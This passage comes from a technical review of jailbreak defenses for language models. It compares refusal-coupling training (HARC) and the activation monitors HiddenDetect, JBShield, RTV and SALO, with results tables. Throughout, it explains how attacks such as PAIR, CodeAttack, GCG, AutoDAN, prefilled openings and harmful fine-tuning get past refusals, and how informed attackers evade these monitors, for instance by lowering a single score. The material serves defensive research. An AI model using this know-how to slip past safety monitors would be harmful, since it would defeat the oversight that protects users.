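Yu and colleagues prepare the model for an attack that removes the refusal component, and Coalson and Hong prepare it for one that removes several refusal directions. HARC instead assumes that the model will still recognize harm to some degree under attack, and it trains the model to refuse when it does.

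The two approaches should therefore fail in different cases. To refuse, a model trained by ablation needs evidence of harm outside the directions that training removed. A HARC model needs evidence along the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction, and it was not trained to refuse when either is missing.

Chua and colleagues argue that coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions makes attacks harder because an attacker has to suppress both signals. But the coupling could also help the attacker. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 after training, ablating the refusal direction also shortens a vector along the harmfulness direction to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ of its original length, whereas it would leave that vector unchanged if the directions were perpendicular. Nobody has tested a HARC model against removal of the refusal direction, the attack that ReFAT and DeepRefusal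 were designed to withstand. Chua and colleagues consider only attackers who are limited to writing prompts.

### Results on small and large models

The tests used 100 harmful requests for each of four attacks that need only the chat interface: PAIR, CodeAttack, DeepInception and PAP, which rewords requests persuasively.

The paper calls its main measure ASR and describes it in the main text as the share of attacks that succeed. But according to the appendix, GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (declined) to 5 (complied fully), and the researchers rescaled the average grade to run from 0 to 1. A value of 0.092 could mean that 9% of answers complied fully, or that 37% received a 2, the grade for a warning or general information, with the rest being refusals in either case. The table therefore lists these numbers as harm scores. The last two columns give the share of harmless requests the model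 refused on XSTest and on CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal.

| Model | Training | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Mean | XSTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.245 | 0.350 | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| | HARC | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.637 | 0.417 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
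| | HARC | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.133 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None added | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.213 | 0.688 | 0.618 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| | HARC | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.242 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.074 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | None added | 0.605 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.632 | 0.523 | 0.004 | 0.027 |
| | HARC | 0.047 | 0.095 | 0.013 | 0.438 | 0.148 | 0.035 | 0.148 |

The average harm score fell by more than two thirds in every model, and three of the four attacks nearly stopped working. Repeating the training on the two small models with three random seeds gave similar results. In those models, average scores on five tests of general ability barely changed, going from 0.668 to 0.670 for Llama and from 0.714 to 0.717 for Qwen.

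On Llama-3.1-8B, two other methods had lower harm scores than HARC. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the safer of two answers, scored 0.067, and RepBend scored 0.078, but both refused far more harmless requests. HARC's advantage is that it kept both harmful answers and needless refusals low.

That advantage shrinks in the large models. After training, the small models refused fewer XSTest requests, but both large models refused more harmless requests on both tests. CoCoNot refusals rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal in the large models as close to the original level, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's fivefold increase. They reused the small models' training settings without retuning them, so a different balance of loss terms might work better.

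### What the prompt and answer losses contribute

Chua and colleagues added the parts of the objective one at a time to find out which ones matter. The averages in this table leave out DeepInception.

| Model | Training | PAIR | PAP | CodeAttack | Mean | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal text only | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.455 | 0.180 | 0.239 |
| | Refusal text and KL | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.390 | 0.233 | 0.065 |
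| | Plus coupling at the prompt | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.270 | 0.120 | 0.039 |
| | Plus coupling in the answer | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.220 | 0.113 | 0.078 |
| | Plus both (HARC) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal text only | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.505 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| | Refusal text and KL | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.490 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| | Plus coupling at the prompt | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
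| | Plus coupling in the answer | 0.210 | 0.110 | 0.330 | 0.217 | 0.104 |
| | Plus both (HARC) | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.340 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The coupling losses cut the average harm score roughly in half on Llama and by more than half on Qwen, compared with refusal text and KL alone, without more needless refusals. But much of the low over-refusal comes from the KL term, which by itself lowered XSTest refusals on Llama from 23.9% to 6.5%, below the original model's 10.9%.

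The case for using both positions is weaker. Chua and colleagues argue that coupling at the prompt can't be enough, because some attacks hide the harm in the prompt. But against PAIR, their clearest example, coupling only at the prompt worked better than coupling only in the answer, in both models. Against CodeAttack, coupling at either position alone worked better than coupling at both.

The full method has the lowest rate of XSTest refusals. On Llama, its rate is 0.4 percentage points lower than the prompt-only version's, a difference of about one request. On Qwen, the difference is 3.1 points, but the prompt-only version had the lower average harm score. A developer could reasonably choose the prompt-only version, which is simpler and performs nearly as well.

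### Why CodeAttack still works

CodeAttack accounts for nearly four fifths of the harm score that remains on Llama-3.1-8B after HARC training. HARC lowered the CodeAttack score only from 0.350 to 0.290 on that model, and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen-2.5-7B. After training, CodeAttack prompts were still among harmless ones on both axes.

Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only amplify a model's existing recognition of harm, and that CodeAttack prompts produce almost none. They add that the gradient of the coupling loss scales with an activation's existing component along each direction, so a prompt whose activations lack such a component produces almost no gradient for training.

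The general explanation is reasonable, but the claim about gradients doesn't follow from the loss. For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the gradient of the cosine $p$ has length

$$\|\nabla_h\, p\| = \frac{\sqrt{1 - p^2}}{\|h\|}$$

which is greatest when $p$ is zero. An activation perpendicular to the harmfulness direction would receive the strongest push, not the weakest.

The more likely obstacle is poor generalization. None of the CodeAttack test prompts were in the training data. The model learned to respond more strongly to the kinds of harmful requests it trained on, and this carried over to PAIR and PAP prompts. But CodeAttack prompts resemble harmless requests in the model's internal representations, and the loss pushes both signals down on harmless requests.

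The difference affects what to try next. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks in the examples used to compute the directions. If generalization is the problem, adding disguised requests to the training data should also help, as long as the data also includes harmless requests in the same format.

In Llama-3.1-70B, CodeAttack's harm score fell much further, from 0.688 to 0.242. A larger model may recognize more of the harm in disguised requests, which would let HARC tie more of it to refusal. Measuring CodeAttack's position along the two directions in the 70B model would test this, but the published projections come from the small models.

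### How easily the training comes undone

Chua and colleagues tested only static attacks, and they say that tests with adaptive attacks are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment.

Chua and colleagues did test an attacker who has the model's weights and can continue training it. Training on about 160 harmful examples removed HARC's protection from Llama-3.1-8B, while CircuitBreaker, which disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, kept some protection until about 400. They attribute the difference to HARC's narrow focus, since an attacker has to reverse a change in only a few dimensions. But ordinary refusal training lacks that focus and failed after about as many examples as HARC, so this can't be the whole reason.

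Fine-tuning of this kind may leave the signals in place. Zhao and colleagues found that it hardly changed the models' harmfulness scores, and they report similar results for the refusal representation. If HARC models behave the same way, the attacker's training teaches the model to ignore both signals, and strengthening them beforehand offers little protection. A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction could then still work after the model has stopped refusing.

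Later safety training can also weaken HARC. When Chua and colleagues followed HARC with DPO on 3,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, the average harm score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.092 to 0.015. But on Qwen-2.5-7B it nearly doubled, from 0.133 to 0.260, and the harm score under the PAIR attack rose from 0.140 to 0.350. Developers should therefore apply HARC last, or repeat the jailbreak tests after any later fine-tuning.

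HARC best suits models that users can reach only through a company's servers, because attackers can't retrain the weights there. For the two small models, Chua and colleagues have published the complete trained versions and the LoRA adapters, which add about 1% to the parameter count. Other teams can therefore run the missing adaptive and direction-removal tests on the original defense, which nobody can do with ReFAT.

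## JBShield and RTV: detecting a jailbreak from the prompt's refusal alignment

Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal and HARC, a monitor doesn't change the model's weights, and a service can use it to block a request before the model writes anything. But the strength of the refusal signal is hard to interpret on its own. A strong signal usually means the model will refuse anyway, and a weak one could come from a jailbreak or a harmless request. HiddenDetect looks for any refusal signal that remains despite the attack. JBShield adds a signal for the jailbreak itself, and RTV (Representation Trajectory Verification) looks for combinations of readings that ordinary prompts rarely produce.

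### HiddenDetect: one score and one threshold

The simplest monitor computes one similarity score and flags a prompt when the score passes a threshold. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of monitor for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It derives its reference vector from refusal words instead of average activations.

The researchers collected a model's answers to harmful prompts and listed the most frequent refusal words, such as "sorry". To find more, they used the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying this matrix to an earlier layer's activation shows which tokens score highest at that layer. The researchers checked the top five tokens at each layer, added any new refusal words to the list, and repeated this until few new ones appeared. The resulting refusal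 vector has a 1 for each vocabulary token on the list and a 0 for every other token.

Some of the 20 tokens in the published list express refusal ("sorry", "unfortunately"), while others describe danger ("deadly", "criminal", "illegal"). The score therefore probably reflects both the tendency to refuse and recognition of harm, which could help against attacks such as DAN that mainly suppress refusal.

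For a new prompt, HiddenDetect takes the activation $h^{(l)}$ at the last token, converts it to vocabulary scores with the unembedding matrix $W$, and compares these with the refusal vector $r$:

$$F_l = \cos(W h^{(l)}, r)$$

To choose which layers to use, the researchers ran six safe and six unsafe prompts and measured the gap between the two groups' average scores at each layer. They kept the range from the first to the last layer where the gap was larger than at the final layer. In the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6-7B, this range was layers 16 to 29. A prompt's overall score is the area under $F_l$ across the range, calculated by averaging the values at each pair of neighboring layers and adding the averages. For example, cosines of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 at three consecutive layers would give 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45.

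The choice of layers strongly affects detection. On harmful requests that appear as text in an image, the AUROC was 0.83 with the selected layers and 0.64 with all layers.

Across four test sets, HiddenDetect's average AUROC was 0.92 on LLaVA, 0.90 on CogVLM and 0.83 on Qwen-VL. Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) independently tested it on LLaVA in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. They measured an AUROC of 0.81 overall but only 0.58, not far above guessing, on FigStep, a collection of requests written into images. Jiang and colleagues had reported 0.85 on images from the same collection. The two teams used different harmless examples and possibly different versions of LLaVA.

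Another basic weakness of HiddenDetect is that it can catch jailbreak prompts only while enough of the refusal signal remains, because a lower score always counts as safer. In the researchers' measurements, jailbreak prompts produced a weaker signal than direct versions of the same requests, and the signal peaked in later layers.

Jiang and colleagues did not test HiddenDetect against an attacker who knows the detector. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did, while evaluating a rival detector. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, attackers with full access to the model and the detector obtained unflagged harmful answers to 78% of requests on Llama-2-7B and 90% on Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model. The researchers attribute this to the use of a single layer, but HiddenDetect reads a range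 of layers. A more likely cause is that it combines them into one score, so the attacker only has to lower that score.

### JBShield: two scores that must both pass

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a model still recognizes the harmful content in a jailbreak, but the jailbreak adds something that makes the model comply. The paper calls these two signals the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept. An ordinary harmful request should activate only the toxic concept, while a jailbreak should activate both.

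JBShield needs 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 examples of the type of jailbreak it is meant to detect. To find the toxic concept, it pairs harmful and harmless prompts at random, subtracts their last-token activations, and uses singular value decomposition to find the vector $v_t$ that explains most of the differences. This vector is closely related to the refusal direction. In Llama-2-7B, the tokens most strongly associated with it include "Sorry" and "cannot", so it seems to capture refusal at least as much as toxicity. The same procedure on jailbreak and harmful prompts gives the jailbreak vector $v_j$. JBShield measures each concept at the layer where the activations of the two sets of prompts differ most.

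A new prompt with activation $h$ then gets two scores:

$$s_t = \cos(h - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(h - \bar h_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j)$$

The score $s_t$ measures whether the prompt differs from harmless prompts in the toxic direction, and $s_j$ measures whether it differs from ordinary harmful prompts in the jailbreak direction. JBShield flags the prompt only if $s_t \ge T_t$ and $s_j \ge T_j$. It sets each threshold where the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most on the example prompts.

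When JBShield flags a prompt, a second component can strengthen the toxic concept in the model's activations and weaken the jailbreak concept, so that the model writes a safe answer itself and the conversation can continue. In tests with nine attacks on five models, this lowered the average ASR from 61% to 2%, while MMLU scores fell by less than 2%.

The detector's accuracy averaged 0.95 over the same attacks and models. On Llama-3-8B it was 0.77 for PAIR and at least 0.91 for the other attacks. These results assume that the defender has examples of the attack. When the researchers calibrated JBShield on one attack and tested it on another on Mistral-7B, accuracy mostly stayed above 0.84 but fell to about 0.75 for an indirect attack called Puzzler.

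Requiring both scores should prevent false alarms on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The JBShield paper tested this on 850 AutoDAN prompts whose harmful content had been replaced. JBShield wrongly flagged 3 to 9% of them on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. On Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B it flagged 81%, so on those models the toxic score did not separate harmful content from the style of the prompt.

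The two-condition rule also makes attacks easier to miss. Suppose each condition holds for 90% of jailbreaks and 10% of harmless prompts, independently of the other. A rule that requires both conditions flags 81% of jailbreaks and 1% of harmless prompts, whereas a rule that accepts either would flag 99% and 19%. The two-condition rule misses more attacks than this average suggests when the attacker knows the rule, because the attacker needs to bring only one score below its threshold, however high the other is.

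Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested JBShield against adaptive attacks, using 50 prompts per attack and model, and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B and at most 18% on the other models. But *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) later reported that attackers who knew the defense reached success rates on Llama-3-8B of up to 53.4% against its detector and 30.7% against its mitigation.

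Those percentages count only the 88 of 100 requests for which the attacker's search produced a candidate prompt, so the attack succeeded against the detector on 47 of the 100 requests. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind left ASR against the detector between 43.6% and 64.1%. In the successful attacks, one of the two scores still passed its threshold on every prompt, but under the rule one score was not enough to flag the prompt.

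### How RTV scores a prompt

Derya and Sunar designed RTV so that an attacker would have to control many readings at once. It also needs no examples of jailbreaks. A defender calibrates it on ordinary prompts, both harmless and harmful, and it flags anything that resembles neither group. The steps are:

1. Compute a refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
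2. For each prompt, measure the cosine similarity between the activation and that layer's refusal direction at the last five token positions. Three layers and five positions give 15 numbers.
3. Calculate the average and the spread of these 15 numbers separately for the harmless and the harmful calibration prompts.
4. For a new prompt, measure its distance to each of the two clusters and take the smaller distance as its score.
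5. Flag the prompt if the score is above a threshold that 95% of ordinary prompts stay under.

The distance in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how a cluster's values normally vary together. For a prompt's numbers $f$ and a cluster with average $\mu$, it is

$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f - \mu)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair of numbers rises and falls together.

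A two-number version shows why this is useful. Let the numbers be a prompt's cosines at two layers. Harmless prompts average (0.1, 0.1) and harmful ones (0.7, 0.7). In both clusters, each number has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so a prompt that is high at one layer is usually high at the other. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.010 & 0.008 \\ 0.008 & 0.010 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 278 & -222 \\ -222 & 278 \end{pmatrix}$$

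If a prompt differs from a cluster's average by $a$ at one layer and $b$ at the other, the squared distance is about $278a^2 - 444ab + 278b^2$. A prompt at (0.2, 0.2) is 0.1 above the harmless average at both layers, which gives a squared distance of 1.1 and a distance of 1.05. A prompt at (0.2, 0.0) has the same straight-line distance from the average, but it is 0.1 above the average at one layer and 0.1 below it at the other, so its squared distance is 10 and its distance is 3.16.

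| Prompt | Cosines | Distance to harmless | Distance to harmful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.05 | 5.27 | 1.05 |
| Ordinary harmful | (0.7, 0.6) | 6.01 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Halfway between the clusters | (0.4, 0.4) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Inconsistent across layers | (0.2, 0.0) | 3.16 | 7.07 | 3.16 |

A threshold of 2.5 would flag the last two prompts, which match the two patterns that Derya and Sunar saw in prompts that had evaded JBShield. At layer 18, those prompts fell between the harmless and harmful clusters, and by layer 32 they had moved closer to the harmful one.

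With 15 numbers, the covariance matrix has 120 separate entries to estimate from 100 prompts, so some estimates will be poor. Derya and Sunar stabilize them with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simple one that has equal variances and no correlations. RTV then caught at least 97% of the attacks on JBShield with 20 or more calibration prompts of each kind, but only 79% with 10.

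RTV is designed to pass ordinary harmful requests, since the model should refuse them without help. The detector that Hua and colleagues built instead flags any prompt that is closer to known malicious examples than to known harmless ones. Its score is the prompt's distance to the harmless examples minus its distance to the malicious ones. In the example, the inconsistent prompt would score 3.16 − 7.07 = −3.9, close to the ordinary harmless prompt's −4.2, so this detector would miss it. RTV would catch the inconsistent prompt, but it would also flag an unusual harmless prompt.

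RTV flags a prompt only when the smaller of its distances to two clusters exceeds a threshold, which means both distances must exceed it. RTV is therefore a two-condition rule like JBShield's, although Derya and Sunar present the single threshold as a way to avoid such a rule. A prompt escapes detection by resembling either cluster. Resembling the harmful cluster usually doesn't help an attacker, because a model with a normal refusal signal should refuse. PAIR might be an exception, since Chua and colleagues found the refusal signal still active under successful PAIR attacks in Llama-3.1-8B.

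### Which attacks RTV catches

At a false positive rate of 5%, RTV flagged all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had created to attack JBShield. At a 1% rate, it flagged 133 of them (81.1%). The AUROC was 0.99.

Those prompts were written without knowledge of RTV, so this was a static test. Derya and Sunar had also studied how attacks of this kind behave at different layers before they settled on RTV's design, which makes the 100% detection rate less surprising. Layer 18 alone caught 97.6% of the prompts, and reading only the last token at all three layers caught 92.7%.

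The false positive rates come from a small test of 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. An FPR of 1% corresponds to two of these 200 prompts, so the 81.1% depends on how a couple of unusual prompts scored. The 5% is an average, since RTV flagged 7% of the harmless prompts and 3% of the harmful ones. The 7% matters more to users, because the model should refuse the harmful prompts anyway. Derya and Sunar say in one place that they set the threshold on the calibration prompts, and in another that they set it on the test prompts. If they used the test prompts, the combined rate is near 5% because they chose the threshold to make it so, and it is weak evidence of the rate on new prompts.

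RTV's results on nine standard attacks were mixed. The table gives its detection rate on 50 prompts per attack at the 5% setting, next to the accuracy JBShield's developers reported on the same model, Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| Templates collected online (IJP) | 96% | 91% |
| GCG | 88% | 98% |
| Suffixes with a prompt template (SAA) | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 97% |
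| PAIR | 58% | 77% |
| DrAttack | 100% | 97% |
| Puzzler | 100% | 99% |
| Translation into Zulu | 100% | 99% |
| Base64 encoding | 100% | 97% |

JBShield had one advantage in this comparison, because it had seen 30 examples of each attack and RTV had seen none. The two columns also come from different sets of prompts and may not measure quite the same thing, so small differences mean little, but the gaps on AutoDAN and PAIR are large enough to take seriously.

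Derya and Sunar explain the low rate for PAIR by its fluent, natural wording, which they say leaves the activations close to those of harmless prompts. Given what Chua and colleagues found, some PAIR prompts could instead be close to the harmful cluster. RTV lets both kinds through, and the published score doesn't show which cluster a missed prompt was near. Reporting the two distances separately would show this without extra computation.

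Some of the misses may also be harmless. In the tests of JBShield, PAIR succeeded on only 30% of requests against the undefended Llama-3-8B. A failed PAIR prompt should look much like an ordinary harmful request, which RTV is designed to ignore. Derya and Sunar do not report how many of the missed prompts got a harmful answer, so the 58% could make RTV look worse than it is.

The perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 raise the opposite concern, that RTV may be flagging unusual text rather than attacks. Hua and colleagues found that detectors fitted only to harmless data tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for malicious ones. RTV uses both a harmless and a harmful cluster, but it still treats anything far from both as an attack. Its harmless prompts for calibration and testing all came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so a harmless question in Zulu might trigger the same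 alarm as a harmful one. Testing RTV on harmless requests in both formats would show whether it can distinguish them from attacks.

### An attacker who knows RTV

Derya and Sunar then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense, including the model's weights, the layers and positions RTV reads, the calibration statistics and the threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. It needed about 515 search steps per request, about 13 times the 40 needed for the attack on JBShield.

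With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval around 7% runs from about 3% to 14%. The increase in search steps is also less of a barrier than the ratio suggests, because 40 steps is a low baseline and every search stopped within 600. Even so, a fall from 53.4% to 7% would be a major improvement if the test was sound.

According to the RTV paper, a prompt could not both get past the model and look harmless to RTV, because the attacker has to weaken the refusal signal to get an answer. In the paper's measurements at layer 18, harmless prompts have positive cosines with the refusal direction, and harmful prompts have negative ones. Weakening the signal would lower a prompt's cosines, moving it away from the harmless cluster.

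This explanation conflicts with Derya and Sunar's own definition of the refusal direction, which is the harmful average minus the harmless average. Moving a vector along a direction always brings it closer in angle to that direction, so the harmful average must have the higher cosine with the refusal direction. In the example from the first section, the cosine is 0.95 for the harmful average and 0.71 for the harmless average. Derya and Sunar report a higher cosine for the harmless average, so their code probably subtracts the averages in the opposite order.

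The reversal doesn't affect RTV's detection results, because it flips the sign of all 15 numbers for every prompt and of the cluster averages, so every distance stays the same. But it removes the basis for the claimed conflict. With the signs as defined, weakening refusal moves a prompt from the harmful side toward the harmless side, which the attacker also needs to do to escape RTV. Yu and colleagues measured this movement for four attacks.

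The adaptive test results fit this reading at least as well. The attacks got past the model's own refusal about 95% of the time, but RTV flagged most of those prompts. If the two goals conflicted, some prompts should have escaped RTV but been refused. Instead, every prompt that escaped RTV also obtained a harmful answer.

A more plausible reason for RTV's resistance is that the model may start to comply once the refusal signal is somewhat weaker, while the prompt is still between the clusters. To escape RTV, the attacker has to move the prompt the rest of the way and keep 15 related numbers in a normal pattern. That is harder than lowering one score, but a better search could make progress on it. The successful attempts took only 181 steps on average, which Derya and Sunar take to mean that some requests are easy and the rest are nearly impossible, but seven successes are too few to tell.

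The formula printed for the adaptive attack also appears to contain a sign error that, taken literally, would make prompts easier for RTV to detect. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the attack partly undermined itself, and the 7% would be closer to a result for a weak attack than to an upper limit on what an informed attacker can do.

Even if the sign error is only a misprint, the evidence covers one model with 8 billion parameters and attackers who can only add text to the prompt. Derya and Sunar did not test an attacker who changes the input embeddings directly, as anyone running an open-weight model can. They acknowledge that such attackers have already defeated Mahalanobis detectors that read raw activations. Other researchers can't check which signs the experiments used until Derya and Sunar release their code, which they plan to do after peer review.

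## SALO: detecting refusal activity earlier in the prompt

RTV reads only the last five tokens of a prompt, where text added after the request has the most influence. SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator) reads every token. Its designers found that the activations most able to cause a refusal come just after the harmful word. An attacker who adds text at the end can't change these activations, because they come before the added text.

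### Copying activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used causal tracing, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones change the output. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one key word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", and then followed these steps:

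1. Run the model on the harmful prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the harmless prompt, replacing the activations at one token position with the saved ones, over three neighboring layers.
3. Check whether the model now refuses the harmless request.
4. Repeat for every position and every group of three layers.

The result is a map of the places where activations from the harmful prompt are enough to cause a refusal. Positions before the key word serve as a control because the two prompts are identical up to that point, so copying activations there changes nothing. The researchers counted only full refusals, since some replacements made the answer begin with "I'm" but continue with "happy" instead of "sorry".

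Hu and colleagues combined the maps for 40 pairs by lining them up on the harmful word. Replacing the activations at that word caused refusals from the early layers on, as expected, since this amounts to swapping the word itself. The tokens just after it are more informative because they are the same in both prompts, so any difference in their activations must come from attention to the harmful word. At these tokens, the effect was weak in early layers and peaked in the middle ones. Over the following tokens, it faded and moved to deeper layers, then partly returned at the last token. They call this pattern the refusal trajectory.

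A second experiment, on 160 pairs, compared the token right after the harmful word with the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the token after the harmful word over three layers caused refusals in more than 60% of cases at its peak, compared with about 30% for the last token. When the researchers replaced six tokens at a time, the last position did slightly better, but the prompts were so short that those six tokens often included the earlier position too.

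These experiments measure how much replacing an activation changes the answer, not how clearly a monitor could read the signal. An activation replaced early in the prompt can affect every later token. A replacement at the last token has to outweigh the influence of an otherwise harmless prompt, so it might have less effect even if the signal there were just as clear.

The experiments also can't distinguish a tendency to refuse from recognition of harm, because Zhao and colleagues found that adding the direction for either one can cause refusals. In "How to make a bomb?", the question mark after the harmful word is also the last token of the request, where they found recognition of harm to be clearest.

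### What text after the request can't change

The models in these studies read text in one direction. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so the activation at position $i$ and layer $l$ depends only on the tokens up to $i$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

If a request ends at token 20 and a GCG suffix occupies tokens 21 to 40, the activations at the first 20 tokens are the same with or without the suffix. The suffix can still change the answer, because the activations at the marker tokens after it depend on both the request and the suffix. A prefilled answer opening comes after the whole prompt, so it leaves all of the prompt's activations unchanged.

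This argument doesn't cover attacks that reword the request, such as PAIR, because they change its tokens. It also doesn't cover text placed before the request, which every token of the request can attend to. Many jailbreak templates put text both before and after the request. Even with a suffix, protection ends at the last token of the request. If the harmful word comes last, the attacker controls the tokens just after it, where the tracing effect peaked.

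In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on last-token activations in three models, then put harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests but only 64 to 87% of the same requests in templates. Doda could find the original request word for word in 35 to 55% of the missed prompts. In all of these, the same probe gave a high score somewhere within the request.

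False positives weaken that result. When Doda took the probe's highest score over all tokens, the probe also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt, so a harmless request in the same template might have scored high too.

Doda's other analysis is better evidence. It compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers and fits two statistical models of how these numbers change from token to token, one on harmful prompts and one on harmless prompts. A new prompt's score depends on which model explains its sequence $z$ of $T$ tokens better:

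$$s(z) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z)\right]$$

This method caught 90 to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe missed, without training on any jailbreaks. It also flagged fewer harmless XSTest prompts, 6 to 15% versus the probe's 23 to 36%. Evidence of harm therefore seems to survive in most of these templates. But Doda did not test harmless requests in the same templates, so the score may partly reflect the template. He presents the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished detector.

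The end of the prompt may also retain more refusal activity than the tracing suggests. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured activations at the end of the instruction during successful jailbreaks. In the middle layers, activity related to the refusal direction still had 56% of its usual strength for harmful requests in Llama-2-7B and 72% in Llama-3-8B. The attacks mainly suppressed a small group of attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer), most of them in the first four layers. Some heads in the middle layers responded more strongly under attack. The choice of layer may therefore matter as much for a monitor as the choice of token.

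### Filters over layers and tokens

SALO uses the raw activations from 11 middle layers at every token, without first computing a refusal direction. These are layers 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

It then applies convolutional filters. Each filter is a learned pattern of weights that slides over the layers and tokens and gives a high output where the activations match it. The filters cover three layers and two, three or five tokens at a time. For each filter $k$, SALO keeps only the highest output $a_k$ found anywhere in the prompt, and it combines these maxima into one score:

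$$v_k = \max_{l,t}\, a_k(l,t), \qquad s = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k v_k\Big)$$

The weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The whole detector has fewer than 20 million parameters and needs no gradients when in use.

Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from two public collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat. They removed jailbreaks and prompts longer than 400 tokens, so any success against jailbreaks must come from what SALO learned on ordinary prompts. The training labels mark whether a prompt is malicious, not whether the model refused it. Although the paper emphasizes refusal, SALO may therefore detect the model's recognition of harm instead. That could help against attacks such as DAN, which mainly suppress refusal.

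Keeping the maximum is the most important design choice. Suppose a filter outputs 6 at one token of a 10-token request and 0 everywhere else, so its maximum is 6 and its average is 0.6. If the same request sits inside a 200-token jailbreak and its activations do not change, the maximum is still 6 but the average falls to 0.03. Replacing the maximum with an average reduced detection of AutoDAN on Llama-3.1-8B from 100% to 0%, and detection of GCG from 85.4% to 75.4%.

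The shape of the filters matters less. With filters that cover only one layer and one token, SALO still caught 80.0% of GCG prompts and 98.0% of AutoDAN prompts.

Doda's results show that taking the maximum score across a prompt can also make a detector useless, because an ordinary last-token probe scores high somewhere in almost any prompt. SALO probably avoids this because its training uses the maximum. A filter that responds strongly to any part of a harmless prompt raises the training error, so the filters have to learn patterns that harmless prompts rarely contain.

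### Detection compared with a linear probe

Hu and colleagues compared SALO with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector flagged. The "no detector" rows give the percentage that failed to get a harmful answer without a detector.

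| Model | Detector | Plain harmful requests | Prefilled opening | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No detector | 97.9 | 24.8 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| | Linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 |
| | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | No detector | 65.0 | 15.0 | 44.6 | 3.2 |
| | Linear probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No detector | 96.9 | 39.8 | 88.3 | 54.4 |
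| | Linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 |
| | SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |

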